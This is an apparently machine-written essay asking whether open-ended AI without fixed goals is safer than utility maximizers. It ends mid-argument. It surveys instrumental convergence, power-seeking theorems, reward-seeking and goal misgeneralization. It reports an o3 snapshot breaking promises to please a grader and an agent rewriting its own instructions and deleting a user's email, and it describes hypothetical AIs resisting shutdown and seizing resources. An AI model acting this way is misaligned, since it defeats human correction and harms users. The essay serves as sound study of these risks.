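# Are open-ended, self-organizing intelligences without fixed goals safer than maximizers?

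## What it means for an intelligence to have no fixed goal

A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected value of one fixed utility function. Much of the classic argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is about maximizers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gives the stock example, a machine whose only goal is to maximize the total number of paperclips. If the danger comes from pursuing one goal, a system without such a goal might be safer. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in his review essay *Superintelligence* (2015) that Bostrom and others mistake a problem with reward maximization for a problem with AI in general. He preferred the account in Weinbaum and Veitas's *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015), which describes intelligence as a process of self-organization through which agents and their values form. *Safety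 Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025), however, counts the lack of a fixed objective among the hazards.

The dispute is hard to judge because "no fixed goal" can mean at least four things, one of which is a kind of maximization.

### Utility, maximizers and final goals

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and a higher number means that the agent prefers that outcome more. Since most acts have uncertain results, decision theorists weight the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the act:

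EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) · U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of outcome o if the agent does A, and U(o) is its utility.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* considers someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk when the chance of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella means staying dry but encumbered in any weather, which is worth 5. Leaving it is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't. Taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so taking it is better. If the three outcomes keep the same order of preference but are worth 4, 2 and 8 instead, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so leaving it is better. The numbers therefore represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. They need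 not measure money, pleasure or self-interest, so someone who would die for a child can have a utility function too.

A person who reasons this way about an umbrella maximizes expected utility once, whereas a maximizer does so in every choice, always with the same utility function.

Such an agent's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, stays fixed. An instrumental goal is a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates the difference with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an AI assistant that cooks her more vegetables has misread her and should have looked for a healthier ice cream. Such mistakes can be serious. In the paper's simplest model, an agent has to pass through an unpleasant halfway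 state, with a reward of −1, to reach a large reward M. If the designers give the halfway state a reward of M/20 because it leads to M, and the large reward comes rarely enough, the best policy under the designers' rewards is to stay in the halfway state forever, which is the worst policy under the true rewards.

A system that keeps changing what it does may still have a fixed final goal. Bostrom points out that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. A paperclip maximizer, for example, might buy wire one day and lobby a government the next, both to make more paperclips.

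### Reward and goal

In machine learning, the total reward used in reinforcement learning looks a lot like utility. An agent learns by trial and error, and a reward function returns a number after each step. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the total reward. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write this total as Σ γ^t r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Many in the field also accept the "reward hypothesis", that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that this restricts what can count as a goal, because a single number per step cannot represent outcomes that can't be compared with each other.

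Even a reward function that perfectly captures the designers' goal may not give the agent that goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of someone eating pizza with friends. The taste releases reward in the brain, which then strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as that these friends are fun or that the shop is nearby. These thoughts need not be about reward. Similarly, an agent rewarded for putting trash in a can picks up habits of spotting and carrying trash, but it doesn't have to learn to seek the button that delivers the reward. Turner would call an agent a true "reward optimizer" if it reliably chose the reward without the task over the task without the reward. He limits his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and not everyone accepts even the general conclusion. A later forum question, *When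 is reward ever the optimization target*, cites the writer Gwern's reply that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward.

Experiments show that an agent can learn a goal different from the one it was rewarded for. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward was for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still handling the obstacles competently. It had learned to go right rather than to reach the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, which suggests that an agent's goal depends on details of training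 that the reward function doesn't specify.

Training can also lead a model to seek the reward itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each on invented documents, so that one copy would believe that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task and another that it rewards honesty. They then gave the copies a task that tempted them to break an explicit promise. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when trained to believe that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% when trained to believe that it rewards honesty. The early snapshot did so 40% and 24% of the time. The model's behavior had come to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. Højmark and colleagues note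 that their measure does not distinguish a model that seeks approval as a final goal from one that seeks it as a means.

We cannot infer a system's goals from its reward function, and a system may have goals even if its designers never specified any.

### Four meanings of "no fixed goal"

Having no fixed goal can mean searching without a target. A person searches this way when they wander through a flea market without a shopping list and pick up whatever looks unlike the things already in their bag. The AI counterpart is novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that selects candidates for behaving in new ways rather than for performing well. According to *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026), novelty search consistently outperformed goal-driven search on deceptive problems, where apparent progress leads away from the solution. The same paper objects that novelty search only replaces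 one objective with another. That seems right about the selection rule, but the candidates themselves need not pursue novelty, because the score is part of the process that selects them.

Researchers call such processes open-ended search, but they disagree about what "open-ended" means. Sheth and colleagues adopt a definition under which the system's products must become harder to predict for an observer who has stopped learning, and easier to predict for one who studies more of their history. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, reply that a system could meet both conditions without getting better at anything, and that the field still has no coherent definition. They propose measuring the minimum information an agent needs about its environment to reach a given level of expected reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep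 that quantity growing at a steady rate. A choice among finitely many options doesn't qualify, because identifying one option takes a limited amount of information. Their example of an environment that does qualify works like an endless row of switches with hidden values. Roughly one in six adds to the reward and the rest subtract from it, so there are always more good ones to find. An agent that does well there is both an open-ended learner and a reward seeker, so on this definition an open-ended learner can have a fixed objective.

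Other agents, including people, have final goals but do not keep them. Someone may live for music at twenty and for her children at forty, and Bostrom remarks that humans often seem happy to let their final goals drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those goals are. The AI examples so far are modest. Sheth and colleagues relay a report that OpenClaw, an autonomous software agent, scheduled a nightly job that appended new behavioral instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the resulting drift for two weeks. Such instructions help to steer the agent, though it is debatable whether they amount to final goals. The CoinRun agent came out of training with the wrong goal but kept it, so it is not an example of this kind.

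Other agents have a fixed drive but no fixed outcome to reach. Aubret and colleagues contrast a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting with a classmate who does it for the grade. The interested student doesn't need a particular result in mind. Reinforcement learning researchers imitate this with intrinsic motivation, in which they compute reward from the agent's own learning or influence rather than from an outside task. An agent with a curiosity reward, for instance, earns it by encountering things it cannot yet predict, or by getting better at predicting them. Such rewards are useful in games like *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the game's own rewards are so rare that an agent with simple exploration methods never finds them. Empowerment, another intrinsic reward, measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

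These agents still maximize something. The designers put the intrinsic reward into the same sum, Σ γ^t r_t, and the algorithm pushes the sum up as before. What differs is the behavior of the target. A task reward attaches to the same events every time, whereas a room that earned a curiosity reward on the first visit may earn next to nothing on the tenth, so the formula stays put while the places it favors move. "No fixed goal" is true of such a system only if a goal has to be a particular outcome. (And, as with any reward, it remains an open question whether the trained agent ends up pursuing the quantity in the formula or something that merely went along with it.)

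Last, an agent's choices may fit no consistent goal at all. Suppose someone would rather walk than read, rather read than watch television, and rather watch television than walk. No utility function can describe these preferences, because the number for walking would have to be higher than itself. The degree to which an agent's choices fit one consistent set of preferences is called coherence, and this person lacks it. The CoinRun agent is close to an AI example. It had an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated how much reward to expect, and Langosco and colleagues found that the two had learned different stand-ins for the coin. The actor favored a direction and the critic a location. But only the actor chose moves, so this split did not quite make the agent's conduct inconsistent. A fuller example would be a language model that protects a user's privacy in one run and gives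 it up for convenience in the next, with nothing relevant changed.

An agent can fail to fit a utility function without being confused, though. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the encyclopedia's companion entry on rivals to expected utility, lists incomparable goods and risk aversion among the serious challenges to the theory. Someone who cannot say whether a monk's life contains more good than a happy libertine's has a gap in her preferences, but she need not be erratic.

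One system can lack a fixed goal in more than one of these ways. Weinbaum and Veitas, for example, have in mind both a process without a target and agents whose values shift. But we need to keep the meanings separate when we argue about safety. If incoherent agents turned out to be bad at carrying out long plans, that would give us no reason to think a curious agent is safe.

### What "safer" will mean

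A fair comparison of safety requires systems of similar ability, because a weak system is safer than a powerful one more or less regardless of its goals.

The most obvious test of safety is the chance of severe harm. Sheth and colleagues treat risk as the harm an observer should expect from a system's future products, given what the observer knows now, and call a product acceptable if that expected harm stays below a threshold. This estimate goes out of date when a system keeps changing, because a later product may fail even if today's passes. The test therefore has to cover the whole time the system operates, not just the day of its release. Severity matters as well as frequency. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one risks only accidents.

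A second test is whether people can predict the system and correct it. Bostrom suggests that people might be able to predict a very intelligent agent's behavior if its designers succeeded in giving it a stable goal, if it inherited its motives from a human template, or if it has instrumental reasons that agents with many different goals would share. Correction depends instead on corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it, retrain it or shut it down. An unpredictable system might still be tolerable if it reliably stops when told to.

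It also matters whether people can undo the mistakes that get through. A bad draft takes an hour to redo, but nobody can recall a pathogen after its release.

These tests can produce different results for the same event. In another OpenClaw incident that Sheth and colleagues describe, the agent's working memory filled up, and the software that compresses it discarded an instruction to ask before acting. The agent then began deleting its user's email, and the user could not halt it remotely. The harm was tiny by the standards of the literature on catastrophe, but prediction and correction failed almost completely. How much the incident mattered in the end would depend on whether the user had a backup.

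## The case that fixed-goal maximizers are dangerous

In a 2008 conference talk on his paper *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used a robot that cares only about chess as his main example (transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro, 2009). If someone unplugs the robot, it will play no more games, so it has a reason to stop them even if it doesn't fear death. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) adds that a robot that expects its owner to keep trying to unplug it has a reason to kill the owner, even if it doesn't hate them, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It also has reasons to rob banks and break into computers, since money would pay for chess books and tutors, and more computing power would improve its play.

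Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives" and expects a system to act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have a reason to file a tax return without having a drive to, since the trouble caused by not filing would interfere with almost anything else they want. *The Superintelligent Will* divides the argument into two theses, one about which goals an intelligent machine could have and one about what it would do to achieve them. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought both to a wider audience, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend a similar case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

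### Why a smarter machine need not have better goals

The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the thesis is right, we can't count on a machine clever enough to outwit its owner to also see that chess isn't worth killing for.

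Bostrom's defense starts from his definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill for any end, even one philosophers would call irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. Even if this preference is irrational, the man might be very good at planning around it, for example by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays. Bostrom makes the same argument about morality. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan extremely well without having the faculty needed to understand them fully.

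Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the point with titanium cubes in *Orthogonality*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family will find good ways to make them, and won't stop just because the work is boring. Another mind could have the same know-how but take whatever action leads to the most cubes, for no further reason. It might do very well in a written ethics exam, but its knowledge of ethics would affect its actions only where it helped to produce cubes.

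These arguments show at most that such a machine is possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is explicit that the thesis asserts the existence of at least one possible agent, and that some designs suit only some goals. AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care about functions of its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, but nobody could easily make it care about how many diamonds there are in the world. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* complains that people slide from this possibility to the claim that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation, and therefore exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The complaint seems right about anyone who argues that way. But the thesis has a more modest use, which is to answer the thought that intelligence alone would make a machine kind. To show that a bad goal is likely, its defenders need evidence about how people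 actually build these systems. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network during training, most easily produces preferences that are complex, weird and unintended. (Goertzel and Weinbaum attack the thesis itself, because they think that goals and intelligence develop together.)

### The paperclip argument in steps

The instrumental convergence thesis is about means. It holds that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same things, such as survival and resources, because these help with almost any goal. Together with the orthogonality thesis, it leads from a paperclip factory to a catastrophe:

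1. An AI has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence doesn't prevent this, by the orthogonality thesis. So far the goal need not be fixed, since the AI only has to have it now.
2. The AI chooses the plan that it expects to produce the most paperclips. This assumes that it is a maximizer at the moment of choice, with one measure for comparing all its plans.
3. The AI can make more paperclips if it is still running next year, so it tries to avoid shutdown. Here the argument relies on a lasting goal. An AI that expected to care only about stamps by next week would gain few paperclips by surviving. (It would have a reason to prevent the change, though, which is the basis of the argument that agents preserve their goals.)
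4. Matter, energy, computing power and better technology would all help it to make paperclips, so it acquires them. A brief goal could justify grabbing whatever is useful today, but building up resources for decades makes sense only if the AI will go on using them for the same purpose.
5. The AI never has enough, because more resources always mean more paperclips. This too depends on the goal staying the same after each success.
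6. People use resources that the AI could turn into paperclips, and they might switch it off. Its goal gives their lives no weight. If it is powerful enough, it removes them. A fixed goal isn't necessary at this point, because an AI could do irreversible harm in an afternoon and want something else by evening.

A maximizer can have reason to acquire more resources even when its goal is limited. Bostrom considers an AI with the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After it has made them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. If it maximizes expected utility and has nothing better to do, it will check again, and then acquire more resources to check once more. Each check is less useful than the last, but the AI continues as long as another would increase expected utility overall. An AI whose goal concerns only one small region of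 space could likewise use distant resources to build computers and defenses for that region.

Bostrom thinks expanding through space could come to require very few resources. An advanced AI might build a single spacecraft capable of copying itself from local materials, and those copies could go on to settle much of the reachable universe. He grants that an agent without the necessary technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may find expansion a waste of effort. Intelligence also takes resources to acquire and maintain, so an agent with reliable advisers may do without more of it. For example, the sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of the brain it no longer needs.

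Good behavior would not prove that a maximizer is safe. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might promote human welfare for years because cooperation gets it more digits. Bostrom expects it to turn on people as soon as destroying them would get it more. If he is right, we can infer little from years of helpful conduct about what the AI would do with much greater power.

### The power-seeking theorem

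Omohundro and Bostrom may have picked goals that suit their argument. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove a similar claim for most goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) explains their theorem in detail before criticizing it.

An agent can have reason to avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value being on, because staying on gives it more outcomes to choose from, and the one it values most is more likely to be among them. For example, an agent might be able to either accept shutdown, which leads to one end state, or stay on and choose among three others. We know nothing about its goal, so we give each of the four end states an independent random value between 0 and 1. Each is then equally likely to have the highest value, so accepting shutdown is best in one case out of four, and avoiding it is best in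 the other three. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, avoiding shutdown would be best 99 times out of 100.

Turner and colleagues prove a more general result, which doesn't assume that the agent's rewards are independent. Their agent moves through a finite set of states, receives a reward in each, and discounts later rewards. They take any beliefs about those rewards and consider every way of swapping the rewards among the states. For instance, four different values can go to four end states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest value in six of them. The theorem compares two actions that lead to separate regions of states. If the futures available in one region include a copy of the futures available in the other, apart from the names of the states, then moving to the larger region is optimal under at least as many swaps as moving to the smaller one. Shutdown is usually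 the smallest region, a single state that leads only back to itself.

They also define power, as an agent's average ability to get what it might want:

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total discounted reward the agent can get by acting optimally from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. E averages over the goals the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the small example, leaving aside the timing of rewards, the best of three random values between 0 and 1 is 3/4 on average, while the value of the shutdown state is 1/2 on average, so staying on gives the agent more power.

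These averages suggest that an agent without a fixed goal could have a stronger reason to avoid shutdown than a maximizer does. Suppose an agent has to choose before it knows which end state it will value, and it cares now about satisfying whatever goal it ends up with. It will compare 3/4 with 1/2 and always stay on, whereas an agent that already knows its values will accept shutdown in one case out of four. This argument gives an agent no reason to keep its options open if it doesn't care about its future goals.

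### Whether agents would act on these reasons

Thorstad admits that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, most agents won't necessarily pursue power just because it would help with most goals. Those that do may pursue it only in the way that most people pursue money, by working for a paycheck. The argument for catastrophe requires the much stronger claim that a wide range of agents would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity.

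In the example with four end states, a competing concern can quickly change the result. Suppose the agent loses 0.25 on the scale from 0 to 1 by resisting shutdown, perhaps because it dislikes deceiving people. Resisting is then best in about half the cases instead of three quarters. If it loses 0.5, resisting is best in about 27%. A theorem that compares the two options without such losses doesn't establish how much an agent would sacrifice for power, or how much harm it would do.

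Thorstad objects more specifically that the theorem concerns only shutdown, and that Turner and colleagues merely conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at the expense of others. He also asks us to imagine replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. If we replaced shutdown in the example above with seven separate sheep-counting end states, staying out of Dreamland would be best in only three cases out of ten. Either this is a remarkably easy way to make AI safe, or a sensible agent would see that the seven states are much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second view, but it means that we can't learn much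 about an agent by counting states.

The original paperclip argument doesn't have this problem. A paperclip maximizer would value all seven states equally, since none of them contains any paperclips, and it would still want to stay out of them. But that conclusion comes from knowing the agent's goal, so it doesn't show that most goals would have the same effect.

Thorstad's last objection is that real agents don't get their values at random. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. If we swapped the values he gives to these outcomes, he would rob her, and if we added blackmail and murder to the list, most swaps would make him prefer a crime. He doesn't conclude that he nearly became a criminal. Similarly, an AI that has learned its values from a reasonably good education could be quite unlikely to have values swapped in this way.

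Thorstad thinks current language models support this. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up the research. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had used this plan to illustrate a badly specified goal. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad accepts that training can produce unintended goals, as when an agent learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of failure the catastrophe argument requires.

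Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that GPT-4o's answer shows that it can work out what a decent agent would say, which their titanium-cube maximizer could do too. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 usually broke its promise when it expected a better grade for doing so, though it could presumably have explained what is wrong with breaking promises. That experiment is better evidence than an interview because it tested what the model did, but breaking a promise to get a better grade is still far from taking over the world.

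### What remains of the thesis

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of instrumental convergence, responding partly to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and partly to *Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. Gallow argues that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. He also suspects that the claim about power is sometimes trivial, since power is obviously useful if it just means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that a superintelligent agent may tend to keep its options open, but that disempowering people could close some of those options, for instance by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

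Tarsney counts an agent as more powerful, whatever its goals, if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. For example, an agent that could only leave the chance of rain tomorrow at 50% gains power if it becomes able to make it 20% or 80%. Tarsney then considers an expected utility maximizer with a random utility function, where no outcome is favored in advance and no set of goals is ruled out. If one position offers everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If that position extends the agent's influence in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. Survival usually counts as more power, because a surviving agent could typically get the same results as a dead one by doing nothing.

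Most real choices give an agent more influence over some things and less over others, in which case the thesis may predict nothing. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that hates one outcome and is equally happy with the others will rule out the bad one, for an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that wants one outcome and finds the others worthless will raise the chance of that one, for an expected utility of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Neither option gives more power in a sense that would let us predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power would let us make such predictions.

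The exception is an agent that could get almost absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximizer would find that attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up a great deal to try. In a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for such power and seeking it is risky, the thesis is much less useful for predicting what an AI will do. Tarsney's results are therefore more worrying the further ahead of everyone else an AI could get and the less it would risk by trying.

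One person can also have power over outcomes without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of very deferential friends ordering pizza. Any of them could get any topping by asking for it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But when agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power must at least partly limit another's.

Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random, and he accepts that these systems might dislike power or want what people want. But he notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough to worry about. The agents he models are certain that their utilities won't change, so his results apply most directly to maximizers with fixed goals.

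### Why defenders think messy goals are no safer

An AI seems more likely to end up with a jumble of preferences, as people do, many of them easy to satisfy, than to care only about paperclips. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an AI would still have a use for more resources if even one of its preferences were insatiable. For example, a diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but most people have no interest in stockpiling oxygen. Their desire to make the world better is harder to satisfy, so someone with both desires still has a use for more resources.

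Suppose an AI has ten thousand goals and can fully achieve 9,999 of them with the output of one power plant. If more resources would further the last goal even slightly, the AI has a reason to take all the resources that remain. This holds even if the last goal is very weak, as long as no other goal counts against taking them. The last goal could be something the AI can never be sure it has achieved, or something it wants to defend forever against possible aliens. On this view, a messier set of goals is worse because it is more likely to contain such a goal. A single modest goal may not be safe either. An AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could spend any amount of energy checking the color and guarding the car against blue paint.

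Yudkowsky and Soares compare people's position to that of chimpanzees. Many humans like chimpanzees and some work hard to protect them, but both chimpanzee species are endangered, mostly because humans also want land and wood. Similarly, an AI could use Earth even if it had the rest of the galaxy available. It would have to give up little to leave people alone, but it would still need a reason to do so.

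The argument about insatiable preferences shows that an AI would want more resources, but not that it would take them from people. One of its ten thousand goals might be to leave people unharmed, and if the AI gave that goal enough weight, it could expand without touching Earth. Similarly, robbing a bank would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but his other values stop him.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that the AI would have to care about people in exactly the right way. They suppose that it devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or decide that nematodes are people and build a paradise for them. Its other preferences could also distort its concern for humans, much as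 people who love nature might still want to rid it of agonizing parasites. They add that an AI with every human value except a love of novelty might give people the same perfect day over and over. These cases show that caring a little doesn't guarantee a good outcome, but they don't show how often training would produce harmful rather than tolerable care, and the chance of catastrophe depends on that.

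The argument so far treats the messy AI as a maximizer with a complicated utility function. Much of it would not apply to an AI that makes a limited effort and then stops. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that a planner that just pushes the world in one direction has a simpler and more stable structure than one that pushes a little, avoids pushing too hard, and doesn't build anything that would push harder.

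In *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform*, a defender of the classic argument replies that goals that change with the situation are unstable. For example, someone who runs after ice cream whenever they see it will be worse at everything else, and will try to correct the habit if they can. The defender expects that the same pressure will eventually give a capable AI a fixed goal, though it is less clear when.

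## The case for open-ended, self-organizing intelligence

The paperclip argument starts with an agent that already has a goal. David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, then at the Global Brain Institute in Brussels, ask in *Synthetic Cognitive Development* (2014) how an agent comes to have goals at all. They use child development as their model, following the stages described by the psychologist Jean Piaget. A newborn has only reflexes. Over the next two years the child learns to repeat and combine them, to make interesting events happen again, to use one thing as a means to another, to search for objects that have disappeared, and finally to picture a new way of doing something before trying it. A two-year-old can want the ball behind the sofa, but a newborn can't, because it has no idea of a ball.

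### Intelligence before goals

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as how well an agent can achieve its goals across many environments. In their 2015 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas object that this definition assumes an agent with a clear boundary, an environment with settled rules, a goal, and some initial abilities. A baby has to work out most of these, and may not yet know where its hand stops and the blanket starts. The agent's boundary also keeps moving. Weinbaum and Veitas follow the psychologist Robert Kegan, who holds that what is part of the self at one stage becomes something the self can observe at the next. For example, a toddler is simply furious, while an older child can notice that she is furious and decide what to do about it.

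A goal defines a problem to solve, but Weinbaum and Veitas think general intelligence begins with forming the problem. They argue that a "universal goal" covering every particular goal makes no sense, because anything an agent does to serve some goals will set back others. Having a goal means taking one perspective among many, and a perspective can take years to form. It can also form between agents; for example, two children who meet in a sandpit may have no definite plans until one of them picks up a spade.

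This is a good objection to Legg and Hutter's definition as a complete account of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the paperclip argument, which is about what a finished agent would do. An account of how agents come to have goals doesn't rule out an agent that ends up with a terrible one. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves describe their theory as a complement to the usual definition.

### How an agent takes shape

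The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon used the word "individuation" for the process by which something becomes a distinct individual. He treated the resulting individual as a pause in a longer process, still full of tensions that may later transform it or break it up. We usually explain change instead as one finished thing becoming another, such as a caterpillar becoming a butterfly.

Weinbaum and Veitas illustrate this with two people who disagree but have to act together. They may settle some points and reach a shared position that neither held before, or they may find that they disagree more deeply than they thought and fight physically. A parent and a toddler at bedtime are in a similar situation. No general rule fixes the result in advance, but each partial settlement rules out some next steps and makes others possible. Once a child has learned to say "no", she can have arguments she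 couldn't have before, and she learns more words from them. Weinbaum and Veitas compare this process to a program that rewrites its own code as it runs.

Most scientists use "self-organization" to mean that a system settles into one of the states available to it, like a ball rolling into one of several valleys. In individuation, the available states can change too.

Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs conflict and try to remove the conflict. In their 2014 paper, Weinbaum and Veitas speculate that a child develops predictably when there is little such conflict and could go in several directions when there is a lot, with emotions helping to select one. Adults may reach new stages less often because less pushes them to.

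Weinbaum and Veitas use "sense-making" to mean drawing the distinctions that turn experience into a world of objects and relations. A baby does this when it starts to treat the ball behind the sofa as the ball it saw a moment ago. The two take the idea from the enactive school of cognitive science, but disagree with its view that a living system makes sense of things by judging how they affect its own continued existence. They think sense-making has to start before there is an individual to preserve, and that it can take an identity apart as well as build one. Most individuals have what Weinbaum and Veitas call a fluid identity, which means they keep most of their features from one day to the next but may become radically different over time.

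Omohundro's chess robot resists being turned off so that it can play more chess. An agent with no commitment to remaining what it is would lack that reason to resist. But the theory also allows for individuals that stabilize and then resist change, so it doesn't imply that an open-ended intelligence will have no survival drive.

### Coordination and values

Weinbaum and Veitas consider a process intelligent to the extent that separate parts become better coordinated, meaning that they regulate each other's behavior while remaining distinct. The parts may change which others they deal with, as when guests at a party where several languages are spoken drift toward people they can understand. They may also change how they behave, as when a baby learns which cry brings food and its parent learns which cry means hunger. A lasting pattern forms only if the influence runs in both directions.

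An appendix to the paper gives a measure of how far a group of parts stands out from its surroundings:

CI(X) = I(X) / MI(X, rest), where I(X) = Σ H(x_i) − H(X)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about a state, in bits. I(X) is how much the connections between the group's members reduce uncertainty about the group as a whole. MI(X, rest) is how much the state of the group tells us about everything else. Suppose a baby's two eyes always point the same way, left half the time and right half the time, and its mother looks the same way three times out of four. The eyes share 1 bit with each other and about 0.19 bits with the mother, so their index is about 5.3. If we group the left eye with the mother instead, the index is about 0.19. An index far above 1 indicates a distinct cluster and an index of 1 or less doesn't, so the two eyes belong together and the mother is part of their surroundings.

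But two eyes that always move together can't do much. Weinbaum and Veitas therefore add operational complexity, which reflects how many different things a system can do. They say the intelligence of the process depends on both quantities but don't specify how. Their formula for complexity also seems to conflict with their description of it. They write that completely unconnected agents have the highest operational complexity, but the formula averages the information that different parts of the system share, which is zero for unconnected agents. They present the mathematics as preliminary, and it would need more work before anyone could use it to monitor an AI.

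These measures don't cover people outside the system, so burglars who anticipate each other's every move could score as well as a happy family.

Weinbaum and Veitas think that values also form along with the agent, whereas in reinforcement learning the reward comes first and guides what the agent learns. They compare this to a large market in which several sellers offer the same good. The price varies at first, but as buyers and sellers hear about other deals, it settles near a level that nobody chose. A child's values start out inconsistent too. For example, she wants another child's ball, but she also wants that child to keep playing with her. Over many afternoons she may settle into taking turns. Her body limits the result from below, through needs like hunger, and her family and society limit it from above. Once a value is stable, it becomes part of who she is and is hard to change.

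The theory explains how values might form, but not which ones will. A market can settle on a price that many people can't pay, and children on a playground can settle on the rule that the biggest child gets the ball. Weinbaum and Veitas accept something close to this when they call open-ended intelligence inherently unpredictable in its final products, and therefore hard to put to use. They leave open whether people could guide the process or combine it with goals, and they had no working model to try this on.

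### Goertzel's argument for safety

The 2015 paper barely touches on safety, although Weinbaum told Goertzel that finding a sane path to advanced AI was part of his motivation. It was Goertzel who used the theory to answer Bostrom. In October 2025, Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, made much the same case against Yudkowsky and Soares. His argument goes roughly like this:

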